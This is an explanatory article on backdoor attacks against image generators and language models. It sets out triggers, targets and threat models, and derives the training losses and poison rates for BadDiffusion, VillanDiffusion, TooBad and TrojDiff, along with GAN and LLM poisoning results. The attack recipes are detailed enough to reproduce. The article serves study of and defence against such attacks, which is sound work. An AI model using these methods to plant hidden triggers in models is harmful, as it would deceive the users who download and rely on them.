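# Backdoor attacks on generative models with adversary-chosen target outputs

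## Backdoors, triggers and targets in generative models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The output that the trigger brings about is called the target. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. Some papers call a backdoor a "Trojan", and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats the terms as near-synonyms in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The NIST glossary adds that the trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, because a trigger that users hit by accident would raise suspicion.

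Much of the early backdoor research dealt with classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories. A generative model produces an image or a passage of text, so the attacker has far more outputs to choose from.

### From a wrong label to any picture

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added altered images to the training set of a detector for US traffic signs. Each altered image had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note pasted at the bottom of the sign, and they labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The yellow square is the trigger and the label "speed limit" is the target. The trained detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered images. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office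 and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

An attacker who backdoors a classifier can choose little more than which wrong label it outputs. Gu and colleagues also attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Each of the ten digits has nine wrong labels, and they tested all ninety combinations. In the worst case, the network failed to output the attacker's label on 0.09% of triggered images.

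Even a model that generates small colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, has 256^3072 possible outputs, a number with about 7,400 digits, because each image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. Nearly all of these outputs look like random noise, but an attacker could in principle choose any of them as the target.

The variety of targets probably matters more than their number. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark for backdoors in image generators, sort the targets into five types. The model may produce one fixed image, add a patch to the image it would otherwise have generated, add an extra object, replace one object with another (such as a dog with a cat), or render the image in a set style such as Picasso's. They say attacks on classifiers have only one type of target, the wrong label. The variety also makes success harder to judge, because someone has to decide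 whether an image is close enough to Picasso's style, while a classifier's label can be checked for an exact match.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Much of the work on image backdoors concerns diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and then generate new images from pure noise. The standard version, from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), has a fixed noising process and a denoising process carried out by a neural network.

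Noising takes a training image x_0 and corrupts it over T small steps. At step t the process shrinks the current image a little and adds a little Gaussian noise, with a number β_t setting how much:

x_t = √(1−β_t)·x_{t−1} + √β_t·ε

Here ε is random noise with mean zero and variance one in every pixel. Write α_t for 1−β_t. After two steps the original image has shrunk by √(α_1·α_2), and the two doses of noise, which are independent, have variances α_2·(1−α_1) and 1−α_2. These add up to 1−α_1·α_2. The pattern continues, so with ᾱ_t for the product of all the α's up to step t, the whole chain collapses into one line:

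x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

This closed form lets the trainer compute x_t at any noise level without simulating the steps in between. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β_t rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule ᾱ_t ends near 0.00004, so the last x_t contains the original image at about 0.6% of its strength, and the rest is noise.

Training is a guessing game. The trainer picks an image, a step t and some noise ε at random, mixes them by the closed form, and shows the result to the network, which has to guess the noise. Its guess is ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the network's weights, and the loss is the squared error:

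‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε, t)‖²

Predicting the noise ε is equivalent to predicting the image x_0, since x_t and ε determine x_0 through the closed form. Ho and colleagues also tried having the network predict x_0 directly, but got worse images early in their experiments.

To generate, the sampler draws an x_T of pure noise and works backwards. At each step it subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise and adds back a small dose of fresh noise z, except at the last step:

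x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t)·(x_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t·z

A thousand such steps turn random noise into an image. Later samplers skip steps, so they run faster but lose some quality, as the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) explains.

The noise and the network's guesses determine the final picture, and nothing in this loop checks it against a reference as it forms. An attacker can therefore make the loop produce any picture they like by retraining the network to guess differently when a trigger is present. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) demonstrates this with an attack called BadDiffusion, in which adding a pair of eyeglasses to the starting noise made a face generator produce one particular picture of a cat.

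The same reasoning applies to flow-matching models, which mix image and noise linearly, x_t = (1−t)·x_0 + t·ε with t running from 0 to 1, and often have the network predict ε − x_0. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) points out that dividing this x_t by 1−t gives a diffusion model's noisy image, with noise of standard deviation t/(1−t). The two families therefore differ mainly in how they scale the noisy image and what the network predicts.

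### Prompts and next-token generation

A text-to-image model works the same way with one more input. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and the denoising network reads them at every step through cross-attention layers, which let each part of the image draw on the relevant words. Most such systems also strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. The network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler amplifies the difference. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, write this as ε̂ = ε_uncond + λ·(ε_cond − ε_uncond). At λ = 0 the sampler ignores the prompt, at λ = 1 it uses the prompted prediction unchanged, and above 1 it pushes further in the prompt's direction. The prompt gives an attacker a second place to put a trigger, perhaps an odd character or a phrase, and the text encoder is a second component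 to tamper with.

Language models generate text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far, a sampler picks one, and that token is added to the input for the next step. The probability of a whole passage w_1…w_n after a prompt is therefore the product p(w_1 | prompt)·p(w_2 | prompt, w_1)· … ·p(w_n | prompt, w_1…w_{n−1}). Training raises the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow in the training text, so nobody has to label the data. A backdoor exploits this training process. If the training text contains enough passages in which the trigger comes before the attacker's target text, the target becomes likely after the trigger and stays unlikely elsewhere. Once the model has generated the target's opening words, they become part of the input and make the rest of the target more probable.

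### What the attacker controls

The literature uses two main threat models (assumptions about what the attacker can do), which NIST calls model poisoning and data poisoning.

In model poisoning, the attacker trains or alters a model and publishes the weights. Chou and colleagues describe the victim as someone who downloads a diffusion model from an online repository and checks that its pictures are about as good as advertised before using it. The attacker can change anything about the training, including the data and the loss function, and can start from someone else's clean model. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) assumes an attacker with the same powers. Some attacks involve hardly any training, such as EvilEdit, which *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a paper on defences, describes as rewriting a small number of parameters in the cross-attention layers without any training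 data.

Adapting a downloaded model to a new task doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a version of their US sign detector whose trigger caused random mislabelling and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new detector scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on stickered ones. A network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so most of the drop came from the backdoor.

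An attacker who can only poison data is much weaker, because they can add samples to a training set but cannot control the architecture, the loss or the length of training. They have the opportunity to do this because developers of large models scrape text and images from all over the web. NIST gives the example of datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, where an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. Publishing cryptographic hashes of the original files lets developers detect this particular change.

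For an attacker who can only plant data, the number of poisoned samples seems to be a better measure of effort than the poison rate, which is their share of the training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had usually assumed that the poison rate mattered most, which would make large models hard to poison. Neither measure is very informative about difficulty for an attacker who publishes weights, because that attacker controls the training set and can poison half of it if that helps.

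Papers do not always distinguish the two threat models. *Backdoor Sentinel* classifies BadDiffusion as data poisoning, but Chou and colleagues state explicitly that their attack alters the diffusion process as well as the data, so someone who could only plant images could not carry it out as published. For any attack, it is worth checking which capabilities the attacker had in the experiments.

In both cases the attacker also needs the trigger to appear in a later input. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks on predictive models in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

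### Two goals and three measures

Nobody will adopt a model that a backdoor has ruined, so Chou and colleagues give the attacker two goals. "High specificity" means that the model produces the target when the trigger is present, and "high utility" means that it otherwise performs like a clean model. Gu and colleagues had earlier expressed the second goal as a threshold, where the user accepts the model only if its accuracy on held-out data reaches some value a*. Because the held-out data contain no triggers, this test doesn't measure specificity.

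Lin and colleagues write both goals into a single training loss that covers many of the published attacks on diffusion models:

L = α·L_prompt + β·L_noise + γ·L_clean

The weights α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1 and are unrelated to the noise schedule above. L_prompt is the squared difference between the model's output and the target image when the trigger is in the prompt, and L_noise is the same for a trigger in the starting noise. L_clean is the squared difference between the outputs of the backdoored and original models on ordinary inputs. An attack on a model without prompts sets α to zero. The goals compete because the same model parameters have to keep every term small.

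Researchers measure the first goal mainly by attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs whose output counts as the target under a given test. For a classifier, the test is whether the output label matches the target label. For a generator, it could be an image classifier that detects a cat, or a multimodal language model that answers questions about the picture; Lin and colleagues use both. An ASR of 95% is hard to interpret without knowing the test, and figures from papers that use different tests are not comparable.

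When the target is one exact image, a simpler measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between the generated image and the target. An MSE of zero means a perfect copy. Chou and colleagues averaged the MSE over 10,000 triggered inputs. MSE doesn't work when the target is a general category such as "a cat", because two excellent cat pictures can differ at every pixel.

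For clean quality the usual figure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares generated images with real ones as groups. An image-recognition network converts every picture into a vector of features. The evaluator then computes the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ (how the features vary together) for the real pictures and for the generated ones, and combines them:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2·(Σ_real·Σ_gen)^{1/2})

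Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and identical statistics give zero. FID depends on the reference images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Ho and colleagues' model scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. A backdoor's effect should therefore be judged by the change in FID from the clean model to the altered one under the same procedure. All three measures have weaknesses that become serious as targets grow more complex.

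### Neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks also make a model produce what an outsider wants, and people sometimes mix them up with backdoors.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often invisibly, so that a clean model makes a mistake. Gu and colleagues compare these inputs to bugs in the model. The attacker has to search for an alteration that works on the existing model, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger freely and trains the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples could be prevented. Their reason, which still seems good, is that neural networks are designed to recognise properties of inputs and respond accordingly, and a backdoor uses this same ability. Diffusion models face both threats. Truong and colleagues note that attackers who cannot change the parameters can still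 craft inputs that make a clean model produce sensitive content.

Prompt injection also works on untampered weights. An application puts its own instructions and some untrusted text, such as a web page to summarise, into one prompt, and the untrusted text contains instructions too. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. An injected instruction works because of its meaning, so another model that follows instructions may well obey it too. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, can be a meaningless string of odd characters that a clean copy of the same model would ignore.

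Poisoning does not always involve a trigger. An attacker may poison training data just to make a model worse overall. In what NIST calls targeted poisoning, the attacker changes the model's answers to a few particular inputs without adding a trigger to them. The distinction between targeted poisoning and backdoors is blurry in practice, even in NIST's own text. Its chapter on generative AI gives, as an example of targeted poisoning, a model that produces bad summaries whenever a query contains a certain trigger phrase, which fits the definition of a backdoor at least as well.

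### When the attacker chooses the target

Backdoors in generative models also differ in when the attacker chooses the target, and this timing greatly affects what the model must learn.

In the simplest case, the attacker chooses one fixed target before training. The trained weights then contain the target, as BadDiffusion's weights contain the cat, so the trigger only has to be recognisable. The outputs may vary even when the target is fixed. A backdoor that turns dogs into cats can draw a new cat every time, but the attacker cannot switch to horses after training.

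An attacker can also train in several fixed targets, each with its own trigger, so that the model holds something like a lookup table. With eight triggers, the attacker can later choose any of eight outputs, which is three bits of choice, but must alter the weights again to add a ninth. Gu and colleagues' digit classifier is a borderline case. In one version, a single trigger made the network report every digit as one higher, so the output varied with the input, but they had fixed the rule in advance.

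A later-chosen target is one the attacker decides on after training and communicates through the input. In *Parasite* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), for instance, the attacker hides the wanted picture inside an innocent-looking one, and the backdoored model recovers it. The weights hold a procedure for reading a target from the input, so the input has to carry enough information to specify that target, which for a detailed image is far more than three bits. A defender who searches the weights for one suspicious picture may find none, since the attacker may not have chosen it yet. The attacker's choice is still limited. Chen and colleagues trained their model on particular kinds of hidden image, such as line drawings of characters, and describe the result as control over specific types of target.

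## A single fixed image as the target

The most exact target an attacker can choose is one image, specified pixel by pixel. Researchers first tried this on autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs), two older kinds of image model, and later on diffusion models.

### Autoencoders and GANs

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that vector. In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) trained autoencoders to rebuild ordinary images but to output one fixed picture whenever the input had a coloured square in a corner. On some training batches they penalised the difference between the output and the input, and on the others they added the square and penalised the difference between the output and the target. On three datasets (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces), the mean squared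 error between the triggered outputs and the target was near zero, while the error on clean images rose by less than 0.001. Autoencoders are easy to backdoor this way because their training already compares each output with a reference image, so the attacker only has to replace the reference.

A GAN has no such reference. Its generator turns a vector of random numbers z into an image, a second network called the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones, and the two train against each other. Salem and colleagues put the trigger in z by setting its last value to −100. The other values come from a normal distribution with variance one, so an ordinary user would never draw −100 by chance. They then added a second discriminator, D_bd, and trained the generator G to maximise

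½·E[log D(G(z))] + ½·E[log D_bd(G(z_bd))]

Here E is an average over random vectors and z_bd is a vector with the trigger. D compares ordinary outputs with the real training data, and D_bd compares triggered outputs with a collection the attacker picked. That collection could be a single picture, but the GAN experiments in the paper used groups of images, such as the digits 0 to 4.

In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) used a single image as the target, a colourful icon of a devil's face. They chose it because it looks nothing like the digits or small photographs their generators normally produce. They first tried plain data poisoning, adding target images to the training set. The generator reproduced the icon reasonably well only when these images made up at least 10% of the data, and at that level the attack was easy to notice and training became unstable.

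This fails because a GAN's training set contains only outputs. In BadNets, each altered photo carried both the yellow square and the false label, so the model could learn the link between trigger and target from the data. A GAN's inputs are random vectors that the trainer draws afresh during training, so a data poisoner has nowhere to put a trigger. If the training set had p target images and n clean ones, a generator that learned the data perfectly would produce the devil's face p/(p+n) of the time for every user.

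The attacker therefore needs control of the loss. Rawat and colleagues used

L = L_stealth + λ·‖G*(z_trigger) − x_target‖²

where G* is the backdoored generator, x_target is the devil's face and λ sets how much the attacker cares about reproducing it. They tried three ways of training with this loss:

- TrAIL trains a generator from scratch, with the usual GAN loss as L_stealth. It needs the full training data.
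- ReD starts from a finished clean generator G and retrains it. Here L_stealth is the average of ‖G*(z) − G(z)‖² over random z, so G* learns to copy G on ordinary inputs.
- ReX uses the same copying loss but freezes the original weights and trains only extra units that the attacker adds to the layers.

On CIFAR-10, ReD and ReX reproduced the devil's face with a squared error of about 0.003, summed over the whole picture, compared with 2.3 for TrAIL and 1.0 for BAAAN's two-discriminator method. ReD and ReX also left clean quality almost unchanged, with FIDs of 51.5 and 51.6 against 51.4 for the clean generator, while TrAIL scored 53.6 and BAAAN 54.3. On the digits, ReX had the largest error of the four (0.41) and ReD the smallest (0.008). ReD did well on both datasets, and it needs neither the original data nor the original training code. This is an advantage with a model like StyleGAN, a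 face generator that takes up to 40 GPU-days to train. Rawat and colleagues also backdoored StyleGAN with modest computing power.

### A second noising process

A GAN generates an image in one pass, so the attacker can compare the finished output with the target and adjust the weights. A diffusion model takes about a thousand steps, and each training example covers only one of them, so the attacker has to decide what the network should output at every noise level. Chou and colleagues solved this in BadDiffusion by defining a second noising process that runs from the target to the trigger and training the network to reverse it.

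Write y for the target image, g for the trigger, and r for a training photo with the trigger stamped on it. Where the ordinary process mixes a clean image with noise, the backdoored one mixes y, r and noise:

x'_t = √ᾱ_t·y + (1−√ᾱ_t)·r + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

At the start, ᾱ_t is close to 1 and x'_t is essentially the target. As ᾱ_t falls towards zero, y fades out and r fades in. The process ends at r plus noise of variance one, written N(r, I). Each step has the same amount of noise as in the ordinary process.

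For example, suppose a pixel has y = 0.8 and r = −0.4 on the usual scale from −1 to 1. When ᾱ_t = 0.25, its square root is 0.5 and the mean of x'_t is 0.5·0.8 + 0.5·(−0.4) = 0.2. At the last step of Ho and colleagues' schedule, √ᾱ_t is about 0.006 and the mean is about −0.392. The mean would be exactly −0.4 if ᾱ_t were zero.

Subtracting r from both sides makes the process look familiar:

x'_t − r = √ᾱ_t·(y − r) + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

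This is ordinary noising, except that it measures everything from r instead of from zero. The ordinary reverse step therefore works too, once x'_t − r takes the place of x_t. Writing it out and moving r back to the other side gives

x'_{t−1} = (1/√α_t)·(x'_t − (1−√α_t)·r − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε) + σ_t·z

The victim's sampler has no term for r, and BadDiffusion does not change the sampler. The only way to bring r in is through the network's guess of the noise. Setting the two formulas equal shows what the network must answer:

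ε_θ(x'_t, t) = ε + c_t·r, with c_t = (1−√α_t)·√(1−ᾱ_t)/β_t

Because β_t = 1−α_t = (1−√α_t)·(1+√α_t), the coefficient simplifies to c_t = √(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t). Since √α_t is always close to 1, c_t is about half of √(1−ᾱ_t).

The training loss now has two parts, one for each kind of sample:

- for a clean image: the standard diffusion loss, unchanged
- for a poisoned sample: ‖ε + c_t·r − ε_θ(x'_t, t)‖²

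The poisoned part asks the network for a slightly wrong guess, and the error is exactly what steers the ordinary sampler to y. (Readers who check the original should know that one line of it has √(1−ᾱ_t) as the coefficient of r inside x'_t, where the definition requires 1−√ᾱ_t.)

The backdoor shifts the pixel only slightly at each step. Ho and colleagues' schedule passes ᾱ_t = 0.25 at about step 370, where β_t is about 0.0074. If the pixel is exactly at its mean of 0.2, the true noise is zero. If the network predicted zero, the sampler would move the pixel to 0.2007, leaving aside the fresh noise. The backdoored network instead predicts c_t·r = 0.434·(−0.4) = −0.174, so the sampler moves the pixel to 0.2022, the mean of the backdoored process one step earlier. The difference is 0.0015, but similar shifts at every step carry the pixel from around −0.4 to 0.8.

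To use the backdoor, the attacker adds g to the starting noise and runs the sampler as usual. A shift of 0.4 in one pixel is less than half the standard deviation of the noise, too small to detect from that pixel alone. But a patch of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours has 588 values, and if all of them shift by 0.4 in the same direction, their average moves by about ten times its own standard deviation, which the network can easily detect. The network then makes the predictions it learned for the backdoored process, and because every poisoned training sample had the same y, every run with the trigger ends at the same picture. Starting noise without the trigger is centred on zero, and the network processes it normally.

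During training, r contains a photo as well as the trigger, but at sampling time the noise contains only the trigger. The derivation doesn't guarantee that the network will treat the two alike, so the evidence that the attack works comes from the experiments.

### How much poison BadDiffusion needed

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned two clean models that Google had published. They fine-tuned the first, which generates 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 images, for 50 epochs (passes through the training set), using two triggers and five target pictures. They fine-tuned the second, which generates 256-by-256 faces in the style of the CelebA-HQ dataset, for 100 epochs.

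They conclude that a poison rate of 5% is enough in most of the CIFAR-10 settings. Their own numbers suggest a higher figure. Across the ten combinations of trigger and target, the MSE between output and target was:

| Poison rate | Lowest MSE | Highest MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 0.106 | 0.338 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.166 |
| 10% | 0.0026 | 0.0095 |
| 20% | 0.00001 | 0.0007 |

At 5%, between a third and two thirds of the clean model's error remained. This average could come from a mixture of perfect copies and complete misses, but the attack is unreliable either way. At 10% most outputs must be close to the target, and at 20% the copies are nearly exact. On the faces, 20% gave an MSE of 0.0033 for the eyeglasses trigger and cat target, but a second trigger-target pair was still at 0.066 and needed 30%.

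A 5% poison rate gives better results when training lasts longer. Chou and colleagues also trained two CIFAR-10 models from scratch for 400 epochs, and there a 5% poison rate was enough for an MSE below 0.0001. The error seems to depend on how many times the network is trained on a poisoned sample. With 50,000 training images, a 5% poison rate for 50 epochs gives 125,000 such exposures, and 20% for 10 epochs gives 100,000. For one target, a hat, these two settings produced similar errors of 0.074 and 0.084. The number of exposures is only a rough guide, though, since at 250,000 exposures the error for the same hat was 0.007 with a 10% poison rate and 0.0007 with 50%.

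Clean quality seemed to improve, with the FID falling from 14.8 for the original CIFAR-10 model to between 7.7 and 12.9 for the models with 20% poison. The extra 50 epochs of training are a more likely explanation than the backdoor. Testing this requires a model with the same fine-tuning and no poison. Chou and colleagues trained one and describe it as better than the original, but they report an FID of 28.59 for it, which is much worse. One of the two statements must be a mistake, so the experiment doesn't settle how much the backdoor affects quality. With a plain grey box as the trigger, very high poison rates clearly reduced quality, and the FID rose as high as 55 at 90% poison.

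### Why faster samplers broke the attack

Few users want to wait for a thousand sampling steps, so many use samplers such as DDIM and DPM-Solver, which produce an image in 20 to 50. BadDiffusion performed poorly with these samplers. In the original tests, at a 10% poison rate, the MSE rose from below 0.01 with the standard sampler to between 0.11 and 0.13 with the fast ones, close to a clean model's score. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the fast samplers dropping the assumption that each step depends only on the previous one.

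*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023), published by the same team a few months later, gave a more precise explanation, tracing the failure to how much randomness the sampler adds. A deterministic sampler leaves out the fresh noise that the standard one adds at each step, so it subtracts only about half as much predicted noise to keep the noise level on schedule. BadDiffusion's steering is part of the predicted noise, so it is also roughly halved. In the pixel example, a deterministic step would move the value from 0.2 to 0.2015 instead of the required 0.2022.

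The remedy is to double the correction, from c_t·r to about √(1−ᾱ_t)·r. Chou and colleagues built this into a general framework that covers many kinds of diffusion model. The noising process becomes

x'_t = α̂(t)·y + ρ̂(t)·r + β̂(t)·ε

with three schedules that say how much target, trigger and noise each step contains. The loss for a poisoned sample is

‖ε − (2/(1+ζ))·(H(t)/G²(t))·r − ε_θ(x'_t, t)‖²

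H(t) is the amount of r needed in the correct reverse step, and G²(t) is the sampler's weight on the predicted noise. Both follow from the schedules. The switch ζ is 1 for a sampler that adds fresh noise and 0 for a deterministic one, so the factor in front is either 1 or 2. With BadDiffusion's schedules, −H/G² equals c_t, and setting ζ = 1 recovers BadDiffusion as a special case.

DDIM allows a direct test because its setting η runs from 0 (no fresh noise) to 1 (as much as the standard sampler adds). Chou and colleagues compared BadDiffusion with the ζ = 0 version of VillanDiffusion at a 20% poison rate, with a stop sign as the trigger and the hat as the target. A clean model has an MSE of 0.241 on this task.

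| η | BadDiffusion | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.00004 |
| 0.4 | 0.237 | 0.0026 |
| 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.146 |

Each attack works at its own end of the scale and fails at the other, which strongly supports the explanation. (A sentence in the paper's main text reverses the two ends, but the appendix and the data agree with the theory.) The table also shows that each set of weights works for only one type of sampler, a weakness obscured by the word "unified" in the paper's subtitle, and that neither attack worked at η = 0.8. The framework can produce a backdoor for either type, but an attacker who publishes weights has to guess which one the user will run. A deterministic sampler is probably a good guess, because fast samplers are popular. TrojDiff, another attack from the same period, avoids the problem by assuming that the attacker also controls the sampler.

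### What VillanDiffusion cost on larger models

On CIFAR-10, VillanDiffusion worked with a range of fast samplers at a poison rate of about 10%. Clipping the image to the valid pixel range at every step had stopped BadDiffusion but was less effective against VillanDiffusion. Larger models were harder to backdoor. The CelebA-HQ face model needed a 20% poison rate and 1,500 epochs, and its FID rose by 25% to 85%, a drop in quality that a careful user might notice. Chou and colleagues expect longer training to reduce this drop.

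Two other families of model needed far more poisoned data. Latent diffusion models run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, and one needed a 70% poison rate to reproduce the hat. Score-based models add increasingly large noise to the image without scaling the image down. For these, Chou and colleagues added training samples that contained the trigger without any photo, which also closes the gap between training and sampling described above. When the extra samples equaled 70% of the original dataset, about 70% of triggered inputs produced the target and the FID rose by 12.7%.

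VillanDiffusion can also put the trigger in a text prompt. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, so that adding a word such as "mignneko" to a caption produced a fixed picture of a cat. They left the text encoder alone. The loss is simpler here:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t(x), t, c)‖² + ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t(y), t, c')‖²

where x_t(·) is the ordinary noising of an image, c is the encoded caption and c' is the encoded caption with the trigger added. The second term has no r and no correction. It is the standard training loss for an image y with the caption c', so in principle an attacker could get the same effect by planting captioned copies of y in the training data. A text-to-image dataset contains inputs as well as outputs, which gives a data poisoner the place for a trigger that Rawat and colleagues' GANs lacked. In these experiments, however, every clean example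 had a poisoned twin with equal weight, which is far more than a data poisoner could hope for.

The choice of trigger word made a large difference. The text encoder stayed frozen, so some triggers barely changed the encoded caption, and the denoising network could not distinguish clean captions from triggered ones. With those triggers, the target image appeared about as often for both.

### A trigger that already leans towards the target

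In all of this work, the attacker picks a trigger by hand, and training has to teach the model the whole connection from trigger to target, such as from a stop sign to a hat. Truong and Le (2026) noticed in *TooBad* that some triggers produce a working backdoor much sooner than others under identical training, so they search for a good trigger before changing the model.

A clean model that starts from noise with a stop sign in it usually produces a garbled image, because it never saw such noise in training. What it produces depends on the pattern, and some patterns happen to yield images nearer to the target than others. Truong and Le look for the best pattern δ by minimising

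L(δ) = E‖a(t)·y + b(t)·ε − M(ε + δ, t)‖²

The first two terms are the target image noised to step t in the usual way, where a(t) and b(t) are the schedules for image and noise. M(ε + δ, t) is the partly denoised image that the clean model reaches by step t when it starts from noise plus δ. The average is over random steps and noise. The model's weights stay frozen and only δ changes. Truong and Le also keep δ small and sparse so that it is hard to see.

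The attacker then implants the backdoor with VillanDiffusion's method, using δ as the trigger. The model already drifts towards the target when it meets δ, so a smaller change to the weights is enough. On CIFAR-10, with the hat as the target and 50 epochs of fine-tuning, the attack success rates were:

| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 98% |
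| 10% | 96% | 99% |

A poison rate of 0.2% is 100 of the 50,000 images. In the VillanDiffusion column, most triggered inputs missed the target at a 5% poison rate, which also supports the sceptical reading of the original 5% claim. TooBad was also quicker. At a 5% poison rate, it came close to full success within three to five epochs, while the older attacks needed 30 to 50. Finding the trigger took about five minutes, compared with roughly two hours for the 50 epochs of fine-tuning.

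TooBad kept its advantage on other tasks. At a poison rate of 0.2%, its success rate was 66% with a cat as the target and 63% with a stop sign, and both rose to 99% at a 5% rate. On a latent diffusion model of CelebA-HQ faces, a 5% rate gave 98% success, against 32% for VillanDiffusion. Score-based models remained difficult to attack, and TooBad needed a rate of 25% to reach 69% success and 50% to reach 98%.

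These comparisons may overstate the advantage of TooBad's trigger a little. TooBad spreads its trigger over the whole image while VillanDiffusion stamps on a patch, so the experiments change two things at once, and the better trigger may not account for all of the difference. At a 10% poison rate, TooBad has the lower MSE, 0.0023 against 0.0043. But VillanDiffusion has the higher structural similarity (a measure of how alike two images look, where 1 means identical), 0.986 against 0.961, contrary to Truong and Le's claim that TooBad beats its rivals on every measure at that rate. Where both attacks work, their copies are about equally good. The gap at a 1% poison rate is too wide for either point to explain.

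The low poison rate's practical value to an attacker is less clear. Truong and Le justify it by saying that attackers can usually poison only a small fraction of the training data. But TooBad, like BadDiffusion, alters the noising process and the loss, so its attacker has to train the model and can set the poison rate freely. For that attacker, the practical gains are shorter training and less damage to the model's ordinary images. Across poison rates from 0.2% to 5%, the models with TooBad's backdoor had better FIDs than those with the older attacks.

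## Classes, descriptions and visual concepts as targets

An attacker's target can be a set of acceptable outputs, such as a class of objects like horses, everything that fits a written description, or any picture in a certain style. The model has to keep producing new members of the set, and success is harder to measure than with a single fixed output.

MSE only works for a single target image, so when the target is a set of images, researchers use a judge, usually a classifier or a multimodal language model, to check whether each output belongs to the set. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of outputs judged to match, so it depends on the judge's errors as well as the backdoor. Even a clean model may have an ASR above zero. For example, a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10 are horses, so a clean model trained on them would match the target "horse" about 10% of the time.

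### TrojDiff's three targets

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, attacked diffusion models with three kinds of target:

- a class inside the training data: horses for CIFAR-10, and smiling faces with heavy make-up and a slightly open mouth for CelebA, a set of celebrity photos
- a class outside the training data: handwritten 8s from the MNIST digit collection
- a single image of Mickey Mouse

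Like BadDiffusion, TrojDiff trains the network to reverse a second noising process that ends in noise containing a trigger. The trigger is an image δ, and the triggered noise is

μ + γ·ε, with μ = (1−γ)·δ

This noise has the distribution N(μ, γ²I), with mean μ and standard deviation γ. In one version, the trigger δ is a picture of Hello Kitty and γ is 0.6, so the starting point is 40% picture and 60% noise. In the other, the trigger is a white patch in the corner. There, γ is 1 outside the patch, which leaves ordinary noise, and 0.1 inside it, which leaves nearly pure white.

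The noising process mixes a target image x_0 with this biased noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·(γ·ε + μ)

For a class target, x_0 is a different horse or digit in each training example, while for the single-image target it is always the same image of Mickey Mouse. Each small step in the chain has to add a little of the trigger, k_t·μ, to produce this mixture. Chen and colleagues calculate each k_t in turn and write that they could not find an analytic solution, but one follows directly from the line above: k_t = √(1−ᾱ_t) − √α_t·√(1−ᾱ_{t−1}).

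The training loss is the ordinary one, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², on both clean and triggered samples. Unlike BadDiffusion, TrojDiff needs no correction to the network's guess, because the attacker generates the target with a modified sampler that has μ and γ built in. At each step this sampler estimates the finished image as

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·(γ·ε_θ(x_t, t) + μ)) / √ᾱ_t

and moves part of the way towards it.

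This makes the attack less sensitive to how much fresh noise the sampler adds. With horses as the target, the attack success rate stayed close to 87% as Chen and colleagues moved DDIM's η setting from 0 to 1. BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion failed at opposite ends of that range. But it also narrows the threat, because users run the ordinary sampler, and the published results don't show what happens when someone feeds triggered noise into it.

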